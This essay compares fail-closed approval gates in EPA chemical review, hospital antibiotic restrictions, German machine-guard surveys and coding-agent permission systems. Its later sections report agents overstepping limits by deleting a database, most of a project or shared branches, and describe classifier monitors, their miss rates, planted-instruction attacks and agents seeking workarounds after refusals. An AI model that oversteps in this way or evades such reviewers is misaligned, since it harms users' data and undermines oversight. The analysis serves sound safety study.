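Deemed approval would differ from the system before 2016, when the EPA chose which notices to drop. The notices it now fails to finish include chemicals that staff already suspect of causing harm. If Congress applied deemed approval to the existing backlog, hundreds of chemicals could go on sale at once without a finding. For new notices, the EPA might protect itself by issuing an order just before each deadline, citing too little information, much as Austin refused plats in bulk. The Chamber's second deadline has the same weakness unless Congress also changes the rule on missing information.

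Environmental groups dispute the industry's account of the delays. At a House hearing in January 2025, Maria Doa of the Environmental Defense Fund attributed them to the companies that submit the notices, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Chemicals in Commerce* (2026). The EPA's 2016 fact sheet gives her some support, since it states that few notices arrive with robust test data and that sending information later slows the review. But the law doesn't require companies to run any particular tests before they file, so much of this delay results from the rules Congress wrote.

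The Senate's environment committee released its own draft in February. It proposed a tiered review but left the time limits blank, marked "[XX]-day period" (Borst, *Capito releases draft TSCA reform bill*, 2026). At a March hearing, Democrats argued that the EPA had too few staff to carry out any overhaul (Bloomberg Government, *Republicans Deride ‘Burdensome’ EPA Chemicals Safety Reviews*, 2026). In August, more than 30 scientists, health professionals and campaigners urged the Senate not to weaken the law, warning that children would face more toxic chemicals (SEJ, *Scientists Warn Senate TSCA Overhaul Could Put Children At Greater Risk*, 2026).

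House Republicans had hoped to move their bill by spring, but Congress put off the changes as the November elections approached. In September it extended the EPA's power to charge fees only until 11 December 2026 (Bergeson, 2026, *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority*). Democrats then won both chambers for the Congress that begins in January. Aidala (2026), in *The “Blue Tsunami” Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters*, thinks the outgoing Congress could still renew the fees but probably won't make larger changes to the law. If Congress doesn't renew them, the EPA will lose some of the money for its reviews, and companies with pending chemicals will still need the agency's answer before they can start production.

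## Hospital drug orders and factory guards that people work around

Doctors and factory workers can often get round a block more easily than a company can get round the EPA's fail-closed default, since making a new chemical without the agency's finding is illegal. A doctor can order a drug after the approver has gone home, and a worker can defeat the switch on a machine's safety door. In Philadelphia, a strict block on a risky pair of drugs changed far more orders than a pharmacist's call did, but it also delayed treatment for four patients. Studies of antibiotics and machine guards suggest that people work around a block mainly when it slows their work or leaves them no permitted way to do it.

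### A near-absolute block on two drugs

Patients who take warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole are much more likely to bleed. Hospital ordering software normally warns doctors who order both, but it gives so many warnings about other drugs that doctors tend to ignore its warnings.

In a study published in the *Archives of Internal Medicine* in 2010, Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested a stronger measure, a "nearly hard stop" that blocked the second drug unless the clinician certified that the patient needed both. Penn Medicine describes the certification method as deliberately inconvenient. The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians at two hospitals to either this block or the usual practice, in which a pharmacist contacted the prescriber.

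The trial ran from August 2006 to February 2007 and produced 342 alerts. Strom and colleagues counted an alert as successful if the clinician didn't reorder the drug within ten minutes. The block succeeded for 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%), compared with 20 of 148 (13.5%) under usual practice.

The university's ethics board then stopped the trial early because two patients who needed the antibiotic and two who needed warfarin had gone without them. The delays lasted up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*, though none of the four patients came to harm. The same board had at first rejected the study because it was so sure the block would work that it thought giving other patients only the pharmacist's call would be unethical.

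If the block had worked no better than the call, about 26 of the 194 alerts would have led to a changed order, instead of 111. The block therefore changed about 85 more orders, and it delayed four treatments. Whether that was worthwhile depends on how many serious bleeds those 85 changes prevented, but the trial's main result is a count of orders, not bleeds. In the cost formula, B was probably small for most of these patients, because they could take a different drug, but very large for a few.

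Also, nobody followed up when a doctor abandoned a blocked order. A pharmacist on the phone can learn that a patient has a good reason to take both drugs, as some people with HIV do. After the trial the two hospitals used the pharmacist's call, and about 300 patients a year still received both drugs. An operator with a fail-closed gate could reduce the same risk by having somebody check the blocked requests each day for urgent ones.

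### Reviews of computer alerts

*The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 69 studies of prescribing alerts and found that prescribing improved in 58. It improved in eight of the 13 randomised trials, which are the stronger design, compared with 50 of the 56 other studies. Only 11 studies reported what happened to patients. Seven of these found a benefit, such as fewer falls or shorter hospital stays, while one found more infections after surgery.

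Bell and colleagues compared alerts that demand a response with passive ones that a doctor can read past. Eight of 12 randomised trials and 38 of 43 other studies found better prescribing with alerts that demand a response. All four studies of purely passive alerts also found better prescribing, though none was a randomised trial. Interrupting the doctor may therefore not always be necessary. Even when an alert demands a response, the doctor can usually dismiss it with a click, so these figures don't show how much a hard stop adds.

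A separate review of hard stops concluded that they have an important role but need to be carefully checked for harm and tested with the people who will use them, TechTarget reports. In one study it covered, clinicians accepted the hard stops well, probably because they seldom met one. This fits the Philadelphia trial, in which almost 2,000 clinicians triggered only 342 alerts in six months. A block that appeared several times a day would give doctors much more reason to work around it.

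### Antibiotics after the approver goes home

Many hospitals restrict certain antibiotics because heavy use breeds resistant bacteria. A doctor who wants one must first get approval from a pharmacist or an infectious disease specialist. Few hospitals have a specialist on duty all night, so most need a rule for requests made when nobody is there to answer.

*Evaluation of Antimicrobial Therapy Orders Circumventing an Antimicrobial Stewardship Program* (LaRosa, Fishman and colleagues, 2007) studied a hospital where approvers worked from 8 a.m. to 10 p.m. During those hours, doctors had to page a specialist to order a restricted drug. AHRQ's *Despite prior-approval requirements of hospitals for certain antimicrobials* explains that overnight they could order any restricted drug without asking, but needed approval the next day to continue it. A surgeon who wanted a restricted antibiotic at 9:40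 p.m. could page the specialist and defend the choice, or wait 20 minutes and order it without asking.

Some doctors apparently waited until 10 p.m. to order restricted antibiotics, a practice LaRosa and colleagues call "stealth dosing". Restricted drugs made up 57.0% of antibiotic orders between 10 and 11 p.m., compared with 49.9% during the rest of the day. If the share would otherwise have been the same in that hour, about one in eight of its restricted orders was there because of the rule.

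The next day, patients whose treatment began just after ten were less likely to stay on it than those whose treatment began just before.

| Patients who continued the treatment | Ordered 9–10 p.m., approval required | Ordered 10–11 p.m., no approval required |
|---|---|---|
| Surgical | 98.1% | 60.0% |
| Other | 84.2% | 70.8% |

LaRosa and colleagues take this as a sign that more of the later orders were unnecessary or broke the guidelines. That seems right, but it doesn't show that doctors waited on purpose. A specialist had already screened the restricted orders placed before ten, so the later ones would have fared worse in the morning even if every doctor had ordered the drug as soon as the patient needed it. The jump in restricted orders after ten is better evidence of deliberate timing.

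The shift is also fairly small. Most of the restricted orders placed after ten would probably have come at that hour anyway, and an unnecessary order usually leads to only one night of doses, because the specialist can stop the drug in the morning. But when a doctor waits until ten to avoid a phone call, the patient gets the drug later.

### What approval does to the first dose

An approval requirement can delay urgent treatment. Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore also required approval from 8 a.m. to 10 p.m. and exempted the first urgent dose at night. In *Impact of a Restrictive Antimicrobial Policy on the Process and Timing*, Winters, Thiemann and Brotman (2010) used this difference to compare the same drugs with and without the requirement. They examined 3,251 urgent first orders over a year and counted how many took more than an hour to reach the patient.

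| First doses that took more than an hour | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted drugs | 46.1% (approval required) | 38.8% (exempt) |
| Unrestricted drugs | 36.4% | 36.6% |

Unrestricted drugs weren't slower by day, so the daytime delays weren't simply due to a busier pharmacy or busier nurses. The approval process seems to have delayed about seven in every 100 urgent orders past one hour. It had a similar effect on longer delays. By day, 24.0% of restricted drugs took more than two hours, compared with 16.4% at night.

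The true effect may be larger, because Winters and colleagues excluded 86 orders that fell outside a four-hour window, and these may include the longest waits for approval. They had no data on whether the delays harmed anyone, and they suspect that doctors sometimes mark an order as urgent when it isn't. Approval was only part of the problem, since more than a third of the unrestricted drugs were late as well.

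Winters and colleagues suggest letting doctors give the first urgent dose without approval at any hour and requiring approval only for later doses. This would also remove the reason to wait until ten, because the rule would no longer change then. Doctors might start more restricted drugs during the day, but the specialist could still stop them before the second dose.

### Starting treatment before approval

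When no specialist is available, some hospitals let doctors start a restricted drug and ask for approval later. *Strategies, personnel, and diversity of pediatric antimicrobial stewardship programs*, a survey of US children's hospitals, found that 30 of the 49 programmes requiring approval allowed this overnight. A Chinese children's hospital allowed it between midnight and 8 a.m. to prevent delays, according to *Effect of Financially Punished Audit and Feedback in a Pediatric Setting*. The Vietnamese hospital in *Investigation on the Use and Preauthorization of Carbapenems at A National Hospital* instead lets the head of the patient's department approve the drug outside working hours. A department head is easier to reach than a specialist, but may be more inclined to agree with a colleague.

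Overnight calls about meropenem, an antibiotic for resistant infections, rose sharply at Texas Children's Hospital between 2020 and 2023. The hospital worried about the working hours of the specialists who reviewed the orders, so from November 2023 it allowed one dose between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. without approval. Hellner, Stimes and Palazzi (2026), in *Overnight Meropenem Approval at Stand-Alone Children's Hospital*, found 56 overnight courses over the next ten and a half months, six of which broke the rule by including a second dose. They conclude that the exemption didn't significantly promote overuse. It is hard to be sure without a count from before the change, though almost half of the courses went to children with a history of resistant infection.

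Barnes-Jewish Hospital in St. Louis went further in 2019 and let doctors start certain restricted drugs at any hour and order up to 24 hours' supply. Only an infectious-disease specialist could order more. *Evaluation of a hybrid antimicrobial restriction process* (Smith, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 149 orders from the first eight months and found no delays to first doses. No doctor placed a second 24-hour order to avoid the specialist.

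Of the 43 orders that ended within the first day, 72% met the hospital's criteria, compared with 97% of those that specialists started themselves. Much of the gap came from surgeons who gave one antibiotic to prevent infections, a use the hospital had ruled out because the drug was scarce.

The St. Louis rule only delayed the block until the end of the first day. When the first supply ran out, eight of the 34 patients who needed more had their treatment interrupted. The typical delay was more than four hours. Only two of the eight had another documented reason for the interruption, such as a lost drip line. An AI agent allowed to start a job before approval would have the same problem. If the reviewer still hasn't answered when the provisional permission expires, the agent may have to stop halfway through, so the harness should send the request well before then.

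An approval can also expire without anyone noticing. At Virginia Commonwealth University's hospital, pharmacists weren't supposed to dispense restricted drugs without formal approval. In *Stealth Stewardship*, Kim, Greenfield and colleagues (2023) checked 179 daytime orders and found no documented approval for 43. In 16 of these cases, doctors had continued the drug beyond the approved period. In another 20, the infectious-disease team was already caring for the patient, which suggests missing paperwork more than evasion. A count of unapproved actions is therefore a poor measure of bypass unless someone finds out why each approval was missing.

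### Machine guards and the German surveys

Many factory machines have a guard door with a switch that stops the machine when the door opens and keeps it from starting until the door closes. Like a fail-closed gate, the switch blocks an action until someone meets a condition, although no one reviews the action. Workers can often bypass it with a spare switch key or a short piece of wire.

Germany's accident insurers, whose association is now called DGUV, published a study of the problem in metalworking firms in 2006. They collected 940 questionnaires, about 65% from inspectors and safety specialists and the rest from other people attending training courses. On average, respondents estimated that 37% of guards were out of action at least some of the time. Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth (2006), in *Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines*, split this into 14% permanently out of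 action and 23% temporarily. Safety specialists inside the firms gave a lower figure of almost a third.

Respondents also attributed about a quarter of machine accidents to defeated guards. This figure is rough because the questionnaire that DGUV reprints asked for their opinion, and official accident records didn't note whether anyone had defeated a guard.

Inspectors also examined 202 machines with defeated guards. These machines had been involved in 27 accidents and 13 near misses, though the defeated guard wasn't necessarily the cause each time. Without a comparison group of machines with working guards, these numbers can't show how much defeating a guard raised the risk. Most of the machines were modern (58% dated from 1995 or later), so old equipment doesn't explain the problem.

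DGUV's *Aktuelle Zahlen zum Manipulationsgeschehen* (2024) reports an online survey of 839 people, mostly safety specialists, from a wider range of industries. They estimated that workers defeated guards on 27.2% of machines, 10% permanently and 17.2% for particular tasks. This may not be an improvement on the earlier survey's 37%, because that survey counted guards rather than machines and covered only metalworking. But 57% of respondents thought the practice had become less common over ten years, and 19% thought it had become more common.

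About a quarter of respondents to DGUV's survey knew of an accident caused by a bypassed guard at a firm they worked for or advised. DGUV recruited people through trade fairs, seminars, magazines and social media, so those who had seen such accidents may have been more likely to reply. EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022) puts the number of injuries at about 10,000 a year, some of them fatal.

### Why workers defeat guards

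In the 2006 survey, 43% of the reasons given for working around guards concerned time, including faster work, pressure to perform and higher output. Convenience was another common reason. The remedy depends on which part of the guard slows the work, and these answers are too general to show that.

Frequent stops are one reason workers defeat guards. In the newer survey, 63% of respondents named finding and clearing faults among the tasks for which workers most often do so, followed by setting up the machine (52%) and repairs (51%). A worker who opens the door every 20 minutes to clear a jam has a much stronger reason to defeat the switch than one who opens it once a week. Reducing jams would remove part of the motive without any change to the guard.

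A slow restart lengthens each stop. Suppose a machine jams 24 times in a shift and takes three minutes to restart after the door closes. The worker loses 72 minutes on top of the time spent clearing the jams. If the machine restarted in 30 seconds, the loss would fall to 12 minutes. The German surveys didn't measure restart times separately, so they can't show how much bypassing a quicker restart would prevent.

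Some workers have no permitted way to do the job. The 2006 inspections found machines whose guards workers had defeated for setting up or automatic running. About 30% to 40% of those machines had no safe method of doing the work with the guard in place. Workers often needed to watch the tool cutting, but the guard blocked their view. Respondents rated this a bigger nuisance than the slower pace. *Playing Dangerously with Fire* (Hofmann, 2022) attributes most tampering to protection that doesn't fit the way people have to operate the machine.

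A bypass made for one difficult task often stays in place after the task is done. In 69% of the cases where workers had bypassed a guard for a particular kind of work, they left it bypassed while the machine ran automatically, although 90% of the bypasses were quick to undo. Similarly, a programmer who turns off a coding agent's approval prompts for one long job may forget to turn them back on.

Weak sanctions make it easier for workers to defeat guards. Managers tolerated it in almost 60% of the cases that inspectors examined, and in 14% of cases workers said the firm expected it. Defeating a guard took 12 minutes on average. The manufacturer's technicians had shown workers how to do it in 19 cases, and in ten cases the machine came with the means to do it.

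Workers also rated the risk from the defeated guard lower than inspectors did, at 2.5 on average compared with 4.2 on a scale from one to six. DGUV attributes the gap to experience, since someone who has worked safely with an open guard a thousand times comes to believe that nothing will happen.

The newer survey links managers' attitudes to both bypass and accidents.

| Firms where managers | Machines with defeated guards | Permanently defeated | Firms with an accident from a defeated guard |
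|---|---|---|---|
| Had tolerated it at least once | 33% | 10.9% | 36.8% |
| Did not tolerate it | 22.9% | 5.7% | 17.9% |

Tolerance may not cause the whole difference. Managers may tolerate bypass because the firm's machines are impossible to run with the guards on, and small firms tolerate it more often and consider the problem less when they buy machines. Even where managers didn't tolerate bypass, workers defeated the guards on more than a fifth of machines, so strictness alone is not enough to stop it.

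### Remedies with evidence behind them

The best evidence among these cases supports letting urgent treatment start before approval. At Johns Hopkins, patients got restricted drugs about as fast as unrestricted ones when the first dose didn't need approval. In two small studies without comparison groups, in St. Louis and at Texas Children's, most doctors followed such a rule. Starting early suits antibiotics because one dose seldom does lasting damage and a specialist can stop the next. It wouldn't suit an action that a reviewer can't stop or undo, such as deleting a database that has no backup.

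The German surveys on machine guards mostly record what people believe would work. In the newer one, 72% of respondents favoured intelligent guards, such as cameras that can tell a person from a machine part. Two thirds wanted a clear commitment from management, 54% wanted guards that are harder to defeat, and 49% wanted managers to respond more firmly. Only 42% chose guards that are easier to use, although the 2006 inspections suggest that poor design is a large part of the problem. Most respondents were safety specialists, and machine operators might have answered differently.

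One comparison does support better design. In the newer survey, 45% of respondents said that workers often or constantly defeated movable guards such as doors, but only 15% said so of devices such as light barriers, which stop the machine when someone reaches in. DGUV's explanation is that workers find devices like light barriers less of a nuisance. But firms may use the two types on different machines, so design may not account for the whole difference. Light barriers also can't stop metal that flies out of the machine.

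The 2006 report also recommends a setup mode in which the machine can run with the door open, but only slowly and only while the worker holds down a control. This is a safe fallback because it allows the necessary work at lower risk. On any machine that workers can't set up with the guard closed, this mode should come before stricter penalties and tougher switches, because without it a worker who obeys the rule can't do the job.

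## Coding agents that wait for permission, and what their users do

A programmer can switch off a coding agent's permission prompts in seconds. Users of Claude Code approved 97% of its prompts and started a quarter of their sessions with the prompts off. In an experiment run for Anthropic, people refused about one in seven dangerous commands, while an automated reviewer blocked about nine in ten. Frequent prompts therefore seem to give weak protection, but these data can't show how much the agent's rule for unanswered prompts contributes.

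### A prompt for almost every step

In Claude Code's Manual mode, the agent stops and asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. If a developer asks it to fix a failing test, it can read the code freely but needs permission to change a file and again to run the test. These permission prompts have no time limit, unlike the questions that briefly had a 60-second timer. A developer who approves the change and goes to lunch comes back to a finished edit and an unanswered request to run the test.

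Manual mode was the standard setting until August 2026. Users could reduce prompts by choosing "don't ask again" for a type of command or by writing a rule that allows certain commands. They could also start a session in bypassPermissions, which turns off almost all prompts.

### What users approve and what they switch off

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the most detailed figures on how people use these options.

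| What Anthropic measured | Share |
|---|---|
| Permission prompts that users approved | 97% |
| Plans that users approved | 61% |
| Interactive sessions that started in bypassPermissions | 25% |
| Users who had bypassed prompts or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands | 62% |
| Users with a rule allowing any shell command | 5% |
| Other users with a rule allowing nearly any command | 43% |

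The rules in the last row allow every command that runs a general-purpose programming language, such as Python. These rules are broader than they look, because a one-line Python program can delete a folder or upload a password file. The last two rows add up to 48%, and only 49.5% of users had written any rule for shell commands, so hardly anyone had written only narrow ones. The share of users with a rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

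A user who approves 97% of prompts may still be reviewing each one carefully, because if 97 of every 100 commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer also approves 97%. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that OpenAI's automated reviewer, which is not subject to fatigue, approves 99.1% of the requests it receives.

The lower approval rate for plans shows that users do reject some requests. But a plan gives them more to disagree with than a command does. They may reject one because they want a different design, and choosing "No, keep planning" is the normal way to ask for changes. The gap between 97% approval for commands and 61% for plans therefore probably overstates how carelessly people treat commands.

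### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) compares users by experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with around ten sessions. A turn is the work an agent does from a user's message until it stops.

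Anthropic interprets the rise as experienced users changing how they supervise, letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but part of the rise may come from heavy users who disliked permission prompts from the start. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by February was averaging about five a day.

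Interrupting is also a weaker safeguard than approving. The agent that wiped PocketOS's database took about nine seconds, so a user would have had to notice and interrupt it within that time. When Anthropic had Claude classify 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). None of the five most common reasons was to stop a dangerous action, although some corrections may have done so. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, even experienced users let more than 90% of turns run without interrupting.

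*SWE-chat* (2026), an independent study of real coding sessions, found that users interrupted Claude Code in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, depending on how they worked with it. This is near the lower end of Anthropic's range. Users more often waited for the agent to finish and then asked for corrections. Late corrections can fix a badly written function, but they can't restore a deleted database.

### One dangerous command among the prompts

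To find out whether people read the prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company. The testers worked on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The study recorded whether the tester approved it, and nothing dangerous ran either way.

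Auto mode, Anthropic's automated reviewer, judged the same commands. Anthropic's totals make it possible to work out how often the two agreed.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands and auto mode caught 89%. The testers did worse on the commands that auto mode missed (6 of 116) than on the ones it caught (137 of 937), so having a person check whatever auto mode allowed would have stopped only six more.

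Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Turan's simulation, in which the reviewer made no mistakes on the first 25 requests, looks far too optimistic by comparison. The decline could be due to fatigue, or the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked through fastest. Anthropic doesn't report randomizing when the dangerous commands appeared.

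The artificial setting could have pushed the result in either direction. Testers had no files or customers of their own to lose, which may have made them careless, but knowing that someone was evaluating them may have made them more careful than usual. The experiment also didn't measure how many harmless commands each side would have blocked, so a reviewer that refused everything would have scored 100%.

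Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, because it sells an agent that is more useful when it runs for longer, and it published the experiment on the day it announced that auto mode would become the default. According to *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. The size of the gap needs an outside test with experienced developers working on their own projects, but the 13.6% figure would have to be very wrong for the protection to be good.

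Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review in May and June 2026. A model judged that 6.3% of the manually approved sessions contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. The comparison leaves out sessions that nobody flagged, so it is weak evidence that auto mode is safer. If each mode had 10,000 sessions, and the safety systems flagged 100 manual ones and 300 auto mode ones, the percentages would mean about six harmful manual sessions and seven harmful auto mode ones, so auto mode would be no safer.

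### Evidence from damage reports and from OpenAI

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives independent evidence of what can happen when people stop reading prompts or switch them off. It covers 290 public reports about 13 agent programs, dated February 2024 to March 2026 and drawn mostly from issue trackers. Of these, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 describe demonstrated attacks and 83 describe weaknesses that had not yet caused damage. The paper found that the user's review, or lack of it, contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. The causes included automatic approval and, in 31 cases, prompts that told the user too little.

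In one example, a user asked Codex to replace a word in a file. Codex requested permission for a long chain of shell commands, and the user approved it and chose not to be asked again about the editing command it contained. A short command can be just as hard to judge. "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains. One Cursor user turned off delete protection so the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

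The study is good evidence that approval fails outside tests, but it can't show how often. People post about lost files but seldom about an approval prompt that prevented a loss, and nobody knows how many sessions were uneventful. Program faults also contributed to 218 of the reports and model mistakes to 168, with many reports counted under more than one cause.

Trębacz and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, describe the same three reactions among Codex users. Some switch to Full Access, which removes the restrictions on what the agent can do. Some write rules that are too broad, such as the "sizable minority" inside OpenAI who allowed every command beginning with "python". Others approve commands they don't fully understand. One settings file always allowed Codex to start a second copy of itself with no restrictions, which made the first copy's gate nearly useless.

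OpenAI was also introducing an automated reviewer, so it had a similar commercial interest to Anthropic's. But it was describing a different product, and the broad Python rules it described closely match the ones Anthropic counted. Factory workers who bypassed the guards on machines that often stopped had a similar motive to users who set such rules.

### How auto mode and Auto-review work

Auto mode replaces most prompts with a decision by a second model, called a classifier. When the agent proposes an action, Claude Code first checks the user's own rules, ignoring any as broad as the one for Python. It lets the agent read most files and edit most of the project's files without review, since developers can usually undo those edits. Most other actions go to the classifier.

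Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that checks actions in two stages. It first gives a quick yes or no, leaning towards blocking. If it would block the action, it reasons through the case before deciding. The second stage greatly reduces unnecessary blocks but increases the number of dangerous actions that get through.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
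|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

For every 1,000 harmless actions, the first stage alone would block 85, while the full system blocks four. Anthropic accepted missing more harmful actions in return, which makes sense if people would have switched off a reviewer that blocked 85.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to approve. It also doesn't see the files and web pages the agent has read, where an attacker might have planted instructions. But this means it can't always tell where the agent got a detail. If the agent proposes cancelling job 123 and the user never mentioned that number, the classifier can't check whether the agent found it in a search or made it up.

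Codex runs in a *sandbox*, a restricted area where the agent can work without approval. It needs approval only for actions outside the sandbox, such as accessing the internet. In Auto-review, a separate Codex agent decides whether to approve these actions. It receives more information than Anthropic's classifier does, including the results of earlier actions, and can look things up before deciding.

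OpenAI illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions from its own use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to Auto-review, which approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. A person approving requests by hand would have had to answer 720 prompts instead of three.

### What automated reviewers miss

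Neither company claims its reviewer is reliable enough to guarantee safety. Their tests differ too much to rank the two systems, but they give a rough idea of the range of performance.

| Reviewer | Test | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, first version | 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 17% |
| Auto mode, first version | 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
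| Auto mode, August 2026 | The dangerous commands shown to the paid testers | 11% |
| Auto mode, August 2026 | Artificial attacks by the safety firm Apollo Research | 7% |
| Auto-review, April 2026 | Artificial cases of an overeager agent | 9.7% |
| Auto-review, April 2026 | Artificial attacks through planted instructions | 0.7% |

The 17% comes from the most realistic test, but that test included only 52 actions, so the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. Apollo's figure had been 12% before Anthropic gave the classifier more information about the project it was protecting.

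In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who writes "clean up my branches" may mean only the copies on their own computer, but an agent may also delete the team's shared ones. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, argue that no model can resolve such cases reliably, because only the user has the missing information. They found approval prompts in 15 of the 21 agent products they surveyed. They want people to stay involved, but they also describe users as worn down into "OK-button machines."

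Anthropic has since made the test for consent stricter. According to Anthropic's *permission modes*, a user must name both the dangerous action and the detail that makes it dangerous to clear a block on it. A user can also set a limit in conversation, such as telling Claude to wait for a review before deploying. But the limit may be lost if the conversation grows so long that Claude Code condenses it and drops that message. A rule in the settings file is safer because it doesn't depend on the conversation.

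People and classifiers can also misjudge a command because it may run code that the command itself doesn't show, so the same command can do different things in different projects. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with tasks in which an ordinary request ran a tool that secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Harm occurred in 62.7% of the tasks with auto mode and in 71.6% with no approval. With 102 tasks in each group, that difference could be due to chance. On a broader set of 682 tasks, the figures were 14.8% and 19.7%.

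These results don't measure auto mode as Anthropic sells it. Wu and colleagues ran its classifier on an OpenAI model, and the agent was a Chinese model, GLM-5.3-Flash. The runs without approval also used a different harness. But even with a better model, the classifier couldn't evaluate code that isn't in its input.

Wu and colleagues' system, Caper, runs each command in an isolated container, records what changes, and gives a short report to a model that decides whether to keep the result. In one task, a database update also deleted three tables. Auto mode allowed the command, but Caper's reviewer model detected that the database had shrunk from 32 to 20 kilobytes and blocked it. Caper restored the container to its earlier state, and the agent then made a backup and ran only the update. Harm fell to 7.8% on the tasks with hidden damage, and Caper blocked only 1% of matching harmless tasks.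 This approach is promising for file changes, but it can't recall an email or undo a payment. Wu and colleagues also didn't test it against an attacker who knew how it worked.

Anthropic paid another firm, Trajectory Labs, to test Claude's resistance to planted instructions, and none of the 720 attacks succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. This result is weak evidence about auto mode itself, because the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was 0.09% even with the permission prompts and the classifier off.

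### After the reviewer refuses

When auto mode refuses an action, it notifies the agent, which looks for a safer way to continue. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the ordinary permission prompts return. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes similar limits for Codex, which interrupts the agent's turn after three refusals in a row or ten among the last 50 reviews. Codex also instructs the agent not to use a workaround to get the same result.

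The returning prompts help only if someone is there to answer, and some jobs, such as those scheduled to run at night, can't show a prompt. Anthropic originally ended such a run when it reached the limit. Under the current rules, the action stays blocked and the agent carries on with the rest of its work. Both rules are fail-closed for the action. The newer one saves more of the job's work, but it also gives an agent looking for a way around the block more chances to find one.

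The limit matters because each further attempt at a dangerous action is another chance to get past the classifier. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance, the probability of at least one success would be roughly 43% over three attempts and 84% over ten. These figures are too high, since a classifier that has refused one deletion will probably refuse a similar one. Even so, ending the run seems the better choice for an unattended job with access to anything valuable.

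Auto mode can also leave a request unanswered, for example when the classifier's check times out. Claude Code then denies the action. This fail-closed default causes little disruption because the agent gets the denial at once and can try something else, whereas it might wait all night for a person to answer.

### A thousand dangerous commands

Anthropic's bypass and detection rates can be combined to estimate how much protection Manual mode gave. Suppose agents propose 1,000 dangerous commands, spread evenly over all sessions. A quarter of sessions bypass permission prompts, so 250 commands run automatically and users are prompted about the other 750. If users catch 13.6% of those 750, as the testers did, they stop about 102 commands, and the other 898 run.

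The detection rate for real users may be different, so it is worth trying others.

| Share of dangerous prompts that people refuse | Stopped if 25% of sessions bypass the gate | Stopped if no session does |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 38 | 50 |
| 13.6% | 102 | 136 |
| 50% | 375 | 500 |
| 90% | 675 | 900 |

If reviewers caught commands at the testers' rate, banning bypass would stop only 34 more, because people would approve most of the commands they had to review. The same ban would stop 225 more if reviewers caught 90%. An operator who wants to ban bypass should therefore first check whether anybody reads the prompts.

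If auto mode ran in every session, it would stop 890 of the 1,000 at the rate from the experiment, or 830 at the rate from the 52 real actions. A person who really caught 90% would do about as well or better. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

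Some users of Claude's auto mode still review certain actions themselves. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the software company Gusto, uses auto mode for most work but checks each action by hand when Claude can change live systems. At the self-driving company Nuro, Kai Zhou lets auto mode handle coding but reads Claude's comments on colleagues' code before they go out. Anthropic chose to publish these customer stories, so they don't show how common the practice is.

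The estimate of 102 is probably too high in one respect, because it leaves out the broad rules. If those rules let 300 of the 750 commands run without a prompt, people would see 450 and stop about 61. This calculation also assumes that the dangerous commands are spread evenly, as did the earlier comparison of a strict and a weaker gate.

### Whether waiting causes the bypass

Most of these figures concern prompts that somebody answered, so the rule for silence never applied. That makes them weak evidence that fail-closed gates lead to rubber-stamping and bypass. A developer who clicks yes 100 times in an afternoon is probably tired of the number of prompts. If the gate failed open after a minute, the same developer could ignore the prompts instead, and the commands would still run unread.

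How an agent handles an unanswered permission request matters more when the user is away. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that under the old default, developers couldn't start a large task and walk away, and that some bypassed the checks. At Nuro, Zhou started an agent at 10 p.m. and it worked until 5 a.m. In Manual mode, it would have stopped at the first unanswered prompt. Waiting indefinitely therefore gives people a strong reason to bypass the checks before a long job, even one that needs only a single approval.

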